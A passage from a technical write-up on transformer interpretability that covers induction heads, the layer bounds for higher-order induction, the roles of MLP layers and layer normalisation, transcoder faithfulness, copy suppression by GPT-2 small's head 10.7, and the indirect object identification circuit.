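An MLP layer makes analysis harder, but it may also let a model build an induction circuit with fewer layers than it would need using attention alone. The clearest results are for matching several preceding tokens, as when a model must use both words of "red car" to select "stopped" rather than "turned".

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, studied sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last k symbols. The best prediction essentially comes from finding earlier occurrences of those k symbols and counting what followed them. They call a head a kth-order induction head if its attention score is highest exactly where the k preceding symbols match the last k symbols of the sequence. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1.

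Their "attention-only" models have no layer normalisation as well as no MLP layers. They give two constructions for such models. In one, two layers suffice if the first has k heads, each looking back a different number of positions. The other has a single head per layer and uses depth. Its first layer combines each position with the one before, so every position holds two symbols. The next layer combines each position with the one two places back, which makes four, and each further layer doubles the window. A last layer compares windows. By their Theorem 4.5,

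L = ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉

layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up.

They also prove a lower bound, under the assumption that in every layer except the last, attention depends only on position and not on which symbols are present. With one head per layer, Theorem 6.3 rules out a kth-order induction head in the last layer if

L ≤ 1 + log₂(k − 2)

More generally, if layer ℓ has H_ℓ heads, the last layer can't contain such a head when the product of (H_ℓ + 1) over all earlier layers is at most k − 2.

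The reason is easiest to see in a two-layer model with an alphabet of two symbols and one head in the first layer. Since the first head's pattern is fixed, what the second head reads at a position varies with the symbols in at most two directions, one for the embedding and one for the weighted average that the first head wrote. The table that compares k symbols on the query side with k on the key side therefore has rank at most 2. But the rank must be at least k − 1 for the score to peak only at an exact match, whatever the symbols are. Two layers with one head each therefore fail from k = 4 onwards, and three such layers fail from k = 6.

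### The two bounds conflict

The construction and the lower bound cannot both be right as stated. The construction attends only by position until its last layer, so it satisfies the lower bound's assumption. But for some values of k, it uses fewer layers than the bound allows.

| k | Layers by Theorem 4.5 | Fewest layers allowed by Theorem 6.3 | Theorem 4.5 plus one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | does not apply | 2 |
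| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The case k = 1 is also wrong, because it would let a single layer of fixed size perform induction on texts of any length, which Sanford and colleagues proved impossible.

The likely cause is a miscount in the proof of Theorem 4.5. To match seven preceding symbols, a position must hold eight, its own and the seven before it. That takes three doubling layers, plus a fourth layer to compare the windows. The proof appears to count the comparing layer as one of the doubling layers. Adding one layer removes every conflict, and the corrected number is never more than one above the lower bound. The version that Rajaraman and colleagues published in the NeurIPS proceedings contains the same conflict. The conflict doesn't affect the main conclusion, that the required depth grows with the logarithm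 of k.

The assumption about fixed attention matters more for language models. To support it, Rajaraman and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model on sequences with k = 1 and found that its first-layer head attended almost entirely to the previous symbol, whatever the symbols were. For larger k, the patterns depended somewhat on the input. In the causal scrubbing experiments on ordinary text, the previous-token head's attention pattern also depended on the tokens. The lower bound rules out one way of building the circuit, but a head that selects positions by their content might do better.

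### What layer normalisation adds

A transformer with layer normalisation and MLP layers needs at most three layers, with one head each, for every k (Theorem 5.1 of Rajaraman and colleagues). The embedding dimension grows with the number of symbols but not with k.

The first layer packs the last k symbols into one vector by weighting them with powers of 3. For example, if the only symbols are a and b, and k = 2, the more recent symbol counts once and the older one counts three times. The vector holds the totals for a and b, so the window "ab" becomes (3, 1). The second layer does the same for the window that ends one position earlier, which the key requires. The third layer compares the two vectors.

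A plain dot product fails at this comparison. The table gives the scores for a query window "ab" against each possible key window.

| Key window | Vector | Dot product with (3, 1) | After both vectors are scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.95 |
| ab | (3, 1) | 10 | 1.00 |
| ba | (1, 3) | 6 | 0.60 |
| bb | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.32 |

The wrong window, "aa", has the highest dot product because its vector is longer. Layer normalisation corrects this by scaling every vector to length 1, since two vectors of length 1 have their largest dot product when they are identical. It also subtracts the mean, but this has no effect because the construction stores a negated copy of every vector, which makes the mean zero.

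In this proof, layer normalisation performs the step that attention could not. The MLP layer only copies the packed vector into an unused part of the stream, so that layer normalisation can scale it separately from everything else. Its ReLU changes nothing, because the packed numbers are never negative. Rajaraman and colleagues placed the normalisation after the MLP layer to keep the proof simple, and they state that the result also holds for the usual order.

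The logarithmic bound therefore applies to the equations that Elhage and colleagues wrote but not to their trained models, because layer normalisation could in principle allow those models to avoid it.

The construction also shows that a composition score can be badly misleading. The last head compares the scaled vectors that the MLP layer and its normalisation produce. It takes only a marker directly from an earlier head, to separate the first k positions from the rest. A score calculated from the heads' weights would reflect that marker but not the comparison of symbols, even though the heads perform induction together.

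Trained models can match longer prefixes than the lower bound permits for models without nonlinearities. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers with one head per layer on random sequences of this kind. Two-layer models learned k = 4, and three-layer models learned k = 8, the largest value tested. Earlier experiments by other groups had suggested that two-layer models with one head could do no better than k = 1, but Rajaraman and colleagues trained theirs for longer. Their models had both layer normalisation and MLP layers, so the results don't show which of the two the circuit used, or whether the circuit resembled the construction.

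There is some reason to doubt that it did. The proof guarantees only that two different windows, once scaled, are at least 3⁻ᵏ apart. For k = 8, their dot product could be only about one part in 100 million below that of a perfect match, and the head would need very large weights to tell them apart. The theorem allows this because it lets numerical precision grow with k.

Like Sanford and colleagues, Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a limit on a single attention layer. For k = 3, a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation and MLP layers must satisfy

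2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

where p is the number of bits per number, H the number of heads, d the embedding dimension and T the length of the sequence. With 16 bits, 12 heads and 768 dimensions, this rules out sequences longer than about 38,000 symbols.

### What an MLP layer adds

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces three attention layers to two, with one head in each, by using MLP layers in place of the third. The second head's keys must hold the k symbols before each position, and its query must hold the last k symbols, including the current one. Rajaraman and colleagues used a separate attention layer for each of these windows. In the newer construction, the first head collects the k preceding symbols, and MLP layers calculate the other window from that head's output.

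Take k = 2 and the text A B C, with C as the current symbol. The head writes 0.75 of A and 0.25 of B. The query needs 0.75 of B and 0.25 of C, so the model must drop A, triple what remains and add a quarter of C. To drop A, it first has to isolate it. An MLP layer subtracts 0.5 from every entry and applies ReLU, which leaves 0.25 of A and nothing of B. Layer normalisation scales this up to exactly A, and the rest is addition and subtraction:

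3 × (0.75 A + 0.25 B − 0.75 A) + 0.25 C = 0.75 B + 0.25 C

The same threshold works for every k because the oldest symbol always has more than two thirds of the total weight, leaving less than one third for the others combined. Without ReLU, subtracting 0.5 would lower every entry equally and would not isolate the oldest symbol.

"Two layers" here means two attention layers. Theorem 6, the full statement, requires three MLP layers between them, or two if layer normalisation also acts on the queries and keys. A standard transformer has only one MLP layer there. A variant with two heads in the first attention layer, one for each window, needs no MLP layers if the queries and keys are normalised. An MLP layer can therefore substitute for a second head, but all of these constructions still need normalisation.

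A two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on sequences with k = 3, learned a first-layer attention pattern like the construction's. Attention weight increased from the most recent to the oldest of the three preceding positions and was near zero on earlier ones. The pattern fits the head's part of the account but does not show how the model computes the second window. *What One Cannot, Two Can* also proves that gradient descent finds an induction head, but the proof covers only k = 1 in a simplified model and assumes that the MLP layer already works correctly.

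### Rewriting neurons as attention heads

One way to recover the attention-only equations would be to turn the MLP layers into attention. Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that an MLP layer can be implemented with one attention head per neuron. Their proof covers neurons that use the activation function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) lies between 0 and 1.

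An attention head can reproduce a neuron that turns its input x into x · σ(x). This requires adding a bias token to the text and restricting the head so that each position can attend only to itself and to this token. The head gives a score of 0 to the current position and −x to the bias token, and softmax turns these scores into the weights σ(x) and 1 − σ(x). The head's value is x at the current position and 0 at the bias token, so it outputs x · σ(x). With an input of 2, the weight on the current position is 0.88 and the output is 1.76, the same as the neuron's.

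A rescaled SiLU approximates GeLU, which the 2021 models would have used in their MLP layers, to within about 0.02. It can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. The proof also assumes that layer normalisation doesn't change the bias token or the extra dimension it occupies. Ordinary layer normalisation would change both slightly, so a real conversion would have to exempt them.

Turning each neuron into a head would add 3,072 heads to the original 12 in a typical layer with a 768-dimensional residual stream. A twelve-layer model of this width would go from 144 heads to about 37,000. A two-layer model would still have its 144 pairs of original first- and second-layer heads, but it would also have 73,728 pairs that combine an original head with a former neuron. The number of parameters would hardly increase, because each new head has an internal dimension of 1 and needs only the neuron's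 own input and output weights. The restriction on attention is unusual, but Huben and Morris show that the weights themselves can approximate it. This approximation requires a larger residual stream, and the resulting model trains poorly.

Rewriting neurons as attention heads makes some of the 2021 tools usable. A converted neuron's OV matrix has rank one, and its only non-zero eigenvalue is the dot product of the neuron's input and output weights. A negative value means that the neuron erases what it reads, the same sign that Elhage and colleagues had noticed.

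Converting neurons into attention heads doesn't restore the separation between token and head. In the example with B and A, the new head's attention score is the sum of a part from the token and a part from the previous-token head. But its attention weight is σ of that sum, which doesn't split the same way, because the conversion only moves the nonlinearity from the neuron into the softmax. Freezing the patterns would make the model linear, as before, but would leave thousands of new patterns to explain. The first-layer patterns in the two-layer attention-only model depended directly on the tokens, while the patterns of converted neurons also depend on what earlier heads wrote.

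### Replacing MLP layers with transcoders

Transcoders, which imitate MLP layers, offer a different compromise. They keep the nonlinearity but replace the neurons with features, only a few of which are active at once. If feature f has activation a_f and writes the vector d_f, the MLP term in the attention score becomes approximately

Σ_f a_f(x_j) · e_iᵀ W_QK d_f

The first factor depends on the input text, while the second is input-invariant because it follows from the weights alone. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this division to trace circuits through MLP layers. It trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and applied them to a circuit in GPT-2 small that compares numbers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several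 later layers. It then drew graphs of how features influence one another on a given prompt.

The expression for a transcoder has the same form as the one for neurons. Each activation is still a nonlinear function of the token and the head's output together, so a transcoder doesn't separate them either. It does provide a short list of active features, each ideally with a clear meaning. The benefit depends on whether those features compute their outputs the way the original layer does.

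Training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards the transcoder for matching outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where different algorithms return the same list. The neuron in the earlier example outputs 0.9 when B follows A. If B nearly always follows A in the training texts, a transcoder feature that outputs 0.9 for every B would match the neuron almost perfectly. A researcher who used the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the token alone changes the attention score and that the previous-token head plays no part.

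A small change to the input would reveal the difference. If the head wrote slightly more of A, the neuron's output would rise and the feature's would not. Comparing Jacobians, the matrices that record how sensitive each output is to each input, can therefore catch mismatches that comparing outputs misses. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared the Jacobians of six published transcoders with those of the MLP layers they imitate, in Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match exactly. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons.

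Many transcoder features closely resembled single neurons, and these accounted for almost all of the transcoders' agreement. The remaining features reached only about 0.1, except in the last few layers, so on this test they contribute little to reproducing how the layer responds. They may still be easier to interpret, which the Jacobian doesn't measure.

Results are better where researchers know the correct answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) built a model whose MLP layers add up a small number of known vectors, and tested whether transcoders and sparse autoencoders trained on the layer's output could recover them. Transcoders had 3.8 times less error, and their vectors were on average 53 per cent closer to the true ones by cosine similarity. Learning from inputs as well as outputs evidently helps. But transcoders suit sparse layers, and these layers were sparse by design, while ordinary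 MLP layers may not be.

Cross-layer transcoders carry a further risk, because a feature that writes to several layers can skip the steps in between. Suppose one MLP layer computes "a and b", and a later one combines the result with c. If c is available at the first layer, a single feature, ReLU(a + b + c − 2), gives the same answer in one step with fewer active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this failure in a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit, where the transcoder replaced a deep computation with a sum of shallow ones and still matched the model's behaviour. A graph drawn from such a transcoder could show an early feature acting directly on a later head's keys when the original model produces that effect through several MLP layers. Only interventions on the original model would expose the error.

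## Reading head circuits from the weights of GPT-2 small

An MLP layer's nonlinearity is easy to handle when the layer processes only a single token. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a researcher can run each one through the first MLP layer and store the results. The 2021 tables then work again, with the stored vectors in place of the embeddings. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 10.7 is the eighth head in the eleventh layer.

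### The effective embedding

GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to compute logits, so W_U = W_Eᵀ. Leaving layer normalisation aside, its direct path is W_Eᵀ W_E. This matrix is symmetric, so it gives "Obama" the same logit after "Barack" as "Barack" after "Obama". Its diagonal entries are also large. A commenter on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reports that multiplying GPT-2's embedding of a token by the unembedding nearly always gives that same token the highest logit. Few tokens follow themselves in ordinary text, so re-encoding each token early on should help the model predict the next one.

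McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested whether later layers still need the original embedding, W_E, by deleting it from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output. On 3,000 web documents, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers can do without W_E. But the deletion left everything the first layer had written, including what its heads had gathered from other tokens, so the result doesn't show that one fixed vector per token would be enough.

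The effective embedding is such a fixed vector. For a token t, it is

ê_t = MLP₀(W_E t)

with attention switched off, so that no other token contributes. Write Ê for the matrix with one of these vectors per column. A head's two tables then become

- QK circuit: Êᵀ W_QK Ê
- OV circuit: W_U W_OV Ê

The effective embedding Ê now includes the nonlinear step, which the researcher has already computed for every token. In the previous section, the MLP layer's output at a position was m(e_j + h_j), where e_j came from the token and h_j from the first-layer heads. Ê includes m(e_j) but leaves out any change that h_j makes to the MLP layer's output.

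### How head 10.7 suppresses copying

McDougall and colleagues used these tables to study head 10.7, which mainly lowers logits. Given "All's fair in love and", GPT-2's earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 then performs what they call copy suppression. It attends from "and" to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

In an invented example, the earlier layers give "love" a logit of 12 and "war" a logit of 11, so "love" is 2.7 times as likely as "war". If the head puts an attention weight of 0.6 on "love" and its OV entry for "love" is −5, the logit of "love" falls by 3, to 9. "War" is then 7.4 times as likely as "love".

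In the head's OV table, each column lists the effects of attending to one token. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the entry for the token itself was among the ten most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". This head does the opposite of the copying heads in one-layer models, which raise the logits of the tokens they attend to.

The table also predicted the head's behaviour on real text fairly well. When the head gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most 78.24 per cent of the time. Sometimes the head suppressed a related form even more strongly, such as "prison" after attending to "prisons".

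The QK table needs a different vector on the query side. By layer 10, the residual stream at the current position contains a prediction of the next token, and the head has to match this prediction against earlier tokens. McDougall and colleagues therefore used unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys:

W_U W_QK Ê

Each row stands for a predicted token and each column for a token in the text. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row, so a prediction of "love" matches an earlier "love" better than it matches any other token.

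Because GPT-2's embedding and unembedding are the same matrix, the head might have been matching identical tokens. To check this, the researchers put effective embeddings on both sides of the table, and the diagonal entries ranked much lower. Head 3.0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, instead matched better with effective embeddings on both sides.

Copy suppression probably also explains why some prefix-matching heads lower the logit of the token they attend to, which had puzzled Olsson and colleagues. McDougall and colleagues measured how strongly heads in several models did this on repeated random tokens, and how strongly the same heads suppressed names in ordinary sentences. The two scores correlated strongly among heads that did both, and head 10.7 scored highest on each in GPT-2 small. If an induction head has already predicted a token, a copy-suppressing head will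 attend to that token and lower its logit, without having to match a prefix itself.

A separate method also identified head 10.7. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the output of GPT-2 small's attention layers into features and found some in layer 10 that strongly lower the logit of a token in the context. Head 10.7 contributed most to these features.

Such heads may form in response to earlier copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters during training, using a task with a repeated name, and found that suppression developed after copying. In each trained model, the head that helped most by suppressing the repeated name gave that name between 34 and 93 per cent of its attention. The order of development fits one of McDougall and colleagues' hypotheses, that the heads form to correct indiscriminate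 copying by earlier layers, but is also compatible with another, that they reduce overconfidence. By McDougall and colleagues' measure, head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident.

### How much of the head the tables explain

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of head 10.7's effect is due to copy suppression by removing everything else the head does. For each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowered that token's own logit. They also kept only the contributions from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at the current position, and replaced the other contributions with averages.

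They compared the model's predictions before and after using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If D is the divergence after this restriction and D₀ the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with an average, the share explained is

1 − D / D₀

The same measure applies to stricter tests, in which they recomputed the head's attention from the model's predictions and left its output unrestricted.

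| Part of the head restricted | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Choice of tokens only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Attention recomputed from each token's unembedding direction | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and a fitted scale and offset for each token | 61% |

The 76.9 per cent figure is good evidence for the general account, but it doesn't test the QK table, because the remaining tokens keep their attention weights from the full model. When the researchers recomputed those weights using only the prediction that the table assumes, the explained share fell to 25 per cent.

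The same restriction preserved 82 per cent of the head's average effect on loss, but only 45 per cent when the researchers averaged the absolute change on each token. Head 10.7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them, and these changes partly cancel in the average effect on loss. The output and token restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score is not unique to copy suppression.

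McDougall and colleagues examined what the idealised QK analysis misses in both the queries and the keys. In cases where the head was especially useful, they reduced the keys of the two most attended tokens to their effective embeddings. Attention to these tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. When they instead ran each token through all the earlier layers, allowing it to attend only to itself and the start of the text, the median fall shrank to 0.06. Later layers evidently change a token's vector even without context, and the remaining error suggests that context matters too.

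On the query side, the head also responds to a component perpendicular to the predicted token's unembedding vector. The researchers don't know what this component represents. In sentences with two names, the heads that predict the correct name also write this component, and it affects which name head 10.7 attends to slightly more than the unembedding direction does. The table therefore shows the right kind of match but omits much of what determines how strongly the head attends.

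### First-layer neurons that respond to repeated tokens

The effective embedding treats the first MLP layer as a lookup table for tokens. But that layer comes after the first attention layer, so its neurons can also respond to earlier tokens. Gibson's neurons, which make distinctions such as Commonwealth versus American English, respond to earlier tokens in this way, and other first-layer neurons respond to repetition.

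Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token. Head 0.1 attends most to nearby copies, head 0.5 spreads its attention almost evenly over all copies, and head 0.10 gives about a quarter of its attention to copies. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found evidence of this attention to copies in head 0.1's weights, which produce high attention scores between identical tokens.

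Unlike the 2021 models, GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream along with each token's embedding. When a head attends to identical tokens, their embeddings are the same but their position vectors differ, so the head's output contains information about where those tokens are.

Neuron 1168 in the first MLP layer uses this information. Write p(i) for the amount that the position vector at position i adds to the neuron's input through head 0.5. This amount falls roughly in a straight line as i increases. Suppose the token at position 500 also occurred at position 200. Head 0.5 divides its attention between them and contributes

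½ p(200) + ½ p(500)

If the token had not occurred before, the contribution would be p(500). Since p(200) is larger, repetition raises the neuron's input by half the difference.

On its own, this would not distinguish a repeated token late in the text from a new token early in it, since p is also large at early positions. The other first-layer heads correct for this by largely cancelling the effect of the current position. After the first 200 tokens, the combined contribution from position is nearly constant for a new token, and it rises by about 1 when the attended copies are on average 100 tokens back. The neuron tends to respond to words that return after a gap, such as a key term that appears once a paragraph, rather than to very common words.

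This analysis treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as constant, and it is not known whether later layers use the neuron. But it shows a clear limit of the effective embedding, which is computed with attention switched off and so can't reflect whether a token is a repeat. "Dursley" has the same vector at its first and tenth occurrence, although the vectors can differ in the full model. This could matter for induction in particular, because an induction head always starts from a token that has occurred before.

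### Induction by position

The same position vectors make possible the second induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. It needs no previous-token head, and they call it "pointer arithmetic". In the text A B C A, with the tokens at positions 1 to 4, it works as follows:

1. At position 4, an earlier head attends to the first A and copies its position vector, p₁, into the residual stream.
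2. The induction head's query matrix turns p₁ into a vector that matches p₂.
3. The head attends to position 2 and copies B.

In the standard circuit, K-composition moves the identity of A forward to B's position, where it becomes part of the key. Pointer arithmetic instead uses Q-composition to bring a position to the current token, where it becomes part of the query. One matrix can shift any position forward by one because GPT-2 small's position vectors lie approximately on a helix, where each step is nearly the same rotation.

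It is unclear how much GPT-2 small relies on pointer arithmetic. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for key and query composition in sentences with a repeated name. They took one earlier head at a time and, along its paths to the induction heads, replaced its output with its output from another sentence. Replacing the output of either of two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, had a clear effect through the induction heads' keys, but no head had a significant effect through their queries. The induction heads therefore seem to find the match as the standard circuit does in this task. This may not be true of other induction heads in GPT-2 small. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists six, only two of which were among the main induction heads in the 2022 study.

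### How GPT-2's previous-token heads find the previous token

Previous-token heads in GPT-2 small are also more complicated than in the toy circuit. Head 4.11 still attends to the previous token when every block of ten neighbouring positions shares one averaged position vector, and the model's predictions hardly change. The head therefore can't rely only on matching each position vector with the one before it, which is the obvious way to build a previous-token head. It must get precise position information from somewhere else.

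The position information comes from earlier layers. Since a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, attention patterns contain information about order. Some early heads spread their attention over the preceding text and write updated position information to the residual stream. Heads such as 2.2 and 3.3 then give higher scores to later positions and lower scores to tokens that match the current one.

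Suppose a head's scores for five positions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where the fifth is the current token. Softmax gives 64 per cent of the attention to the current token and 23 per cent to the previous one. If matching the current token lowers a score by 3, the fifth score becomes 2, and the previous token receives 59 per cent. This method works less well when a word appears twice in a row, because the previous token also matches the current one and loses attention.

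Head 4.11 gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all the others combined, compared with about twice as much for head 3.3. It appears to combine the signals from several early previous-token heads. Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupted head 4.11's attention pattern. Averaging the updated position information just before layer 4 did little damage to head 4.11, but the same change just before layer 2 badly affected head 2.2.

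An intervention on head 4.11 confirms that induction uses its output but does not depend on it alone. In a prompt that led GPT-2 small to repeat a list of words, the model predicted "turtle" after "ninja" with 99 per cent probability. Redirecting head 4.11's attention so that it marked "pirate" as the word after "ninja" made little difference by itself. Also doubling the head's output raised "pirate" to 65 per cent and lowered "turtle" to 26 per cent. Other heads probably still supplied the correct previous token, and the altered signal outweighed them only when it was strengthened.

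Like attention-only transformers, GPT-2 small has previous-token heads that feed induction heads, but the first of the two steps, attending to the previous token, takes several layers. A composition score between head 4.11, a previous-token head, and an induction head would detect the connection between them but not how head 4.11 comes to attend to the previous token.

### A task that combines these heads

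Wang and colleagues traced the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John handed a ball to". In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the correct answer is the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

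Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Records the position of the first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Supplies keys to the induction heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Records the position of the first "John" |
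| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Second "John" | Steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Last token | Varies | Mostly takes over if the name movers fail |

The induction heads here help to represent where the repeated name, "John", first appeared. They do not predict the next word, which by induction would be "went", the word after the first "John". The S-inhibition heads collect this information about position through V-composition and pass it to the name movers through Q-composition, which makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

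Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the repeated name's position and its identity by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. The logit difference was approximately

2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The value of t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore mattered more than twice as much as identity. The researchers did not work out how the induction heads encode position.

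Copy suppression explains the negative name movers. Once the name movers have predicted "Mary", heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Copy suppression also partly explains why the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the compensation for the removed heads to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress when no earlier head predicts "Mary". Most of the rest comes from heads that start copying the name themselves.

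When the researchers removed every head outside the circuit, the remaining heads produced 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But the circuit is incomplete. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps as large as 3.09, almost the size of the original effect.

### The MLP layers in the IOI circuit

All 26 components of the circuit are attention heads, but the 87 per cent figure comes from a model with every MLP layer still running. The method for tracing connections also let information pass through MLP layers between heads. An arrow between two heads in the published diagram can therefore represent a direct connection, a route through one or more MLP layers, or both.

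Wang and colleagues examined the MLP layers separately. Removing the first one reversed the sign of the logit difference, as we might expect if later heads use its output to identify names. Removing any one of the other eleven had little effect, but removing all eleven lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that after further training on the task, the first MLP layer was still the only one that made a notable contribution. This supports treating that layer as an extended embedding, but tests of one layer at a time can't rule out that the later ones matter together. Several may do the same job, or the heads may depend on the general effect of the MLP layers on the residual stream. The circuit shows which heads matter when the MLP layers are working, but it doesn't show that the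 heads can do the task without them.

The roles of attention heads and MLP layers may also differ between models. *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* argues that GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, performs the IOI task by composing MLP layers.

### The same task with two attention heads

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained much smaller models on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence contained a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, a second marker and the answer. For example, the answer for "John Mary John" was "Mary". With six names, there were 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with two heads, no MLP layer and no layer normalisation answered all of them correctly.

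A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. This can be explained if the head's attention depends only on position, since the head applies the same OV matrix to every name. If attending to a name raises its logit, the repeated name gains too much in at least one of the two possible orders. If attending to a name lowers its logit, the four names not in the sequence end up with higher logits than the two that are.

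Two heads can together raise the correct name without raising the wrong one. The first head attended about equally to the first two names and wrote roughly c + w, where c is the direction that raises the correct name and w is the direction that raises the wrong one. The second head wrote roughly c − w, so the w terms cancel and the sum is roughly 2c. This description is approximate because the second head's output also had a component in the c + w direction.

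On average, the second head attended to the third name, which repeated one of the first two, and to whichever of the first two differed from it. A single layer can't detect this repetition by comparing the names directly. Each attention score depends only on the second marker and one name, so for a given first and second name, the ratio of the head's attention to them can't depend on the third. The difference in the averages must come from competition for attention, the effect that Shlegeris described.

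The fixed format also makes the task easier because the third name is always the repeated one. A model can therefore add the first two names and subtract the third without checking for repetition. Position was useful to the trained model, since the same architecture reached only about 70 per cent accuracy without position vectors. GPT-2 small, however, appears to rely on repetition. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent.

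A second small model, with two layers of one head each, has a circuit closer to GPT-2's. Its first head gathers information at the repeated name, and its second head reads that information from the final marker. Removing Q-composition lowered the model's accuracy by almost 100 per cent, removing V-composition by 93 per cent and removing K-composition by 27 per cent. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads and name movers also depend on V- and Q-composition, but they form a longer chain.

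The order of the names also affects GPT-2 small. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced features for two versions of a sentence, one beginning "When Mary and John" and the other "When John and Mary". The results largely agreed with the circuit of 26 heads, but the two versions differed in some details. Averaging over both orders would hide these differences.

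The small models solve the task in a fixed format using attention alone. However, every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so their perfect score isn't evidence that they can handle new names or sentence forms. It also isn't evidence that GPT-2 small could do without its MLP layers, since its heads fail when the later MLP layers are missing. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits* suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than a task requires because the same components serve many tasks. GPT-2's induction heads, which supply positions here and predict repeated text elsewhere, are consistent with this. But the small and large models differ in size, architecture, training data and the task itself, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of broad training. One could test the suggestion by training some models on the symbolic task alone and others of the same architecture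 on the task mixed with ordinary text, then comparing their circuits.

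## What induction heads match and copy in large models

The induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model matches and copies tokens because the residual stream there contains only token embeddings and what the first layer's heads have moved between positions. In a large model, many attention and MLP layers may have written to the stream before an induction head reads it. The head could then match two words because they rhyme or mean the same thing, without any change to the circuit.

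### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues examined three heads in their 40-layer model that do different things on suitable text. They also scored all three on repeated random tokens, where only literal induction helps predict the next token.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score | Behaviour on suitable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 | Repeats names, phrases and whole sentences |
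| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 | Follows an earlier version of the text in another language |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 | Matches lines that follow the same template |

On a passage given in English, French and German, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one, even where the languages differed in word order or in how many tokens a word needed. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further, which could explain its low copying score.

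The test text for the pattern-matching head consisted of lines with two words, a colon and a number that labelled the line's template. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the label of "April fish", which is also a month and an animal. A head that matched the last two tokens literally would have attended to the label of "grey bird". On a range of similar texts, about 65 per cent of the head's attention from the colons went to the correct positions. There were four templates, so attention spread evenly over earlier labels would have put about 25 per cent there.

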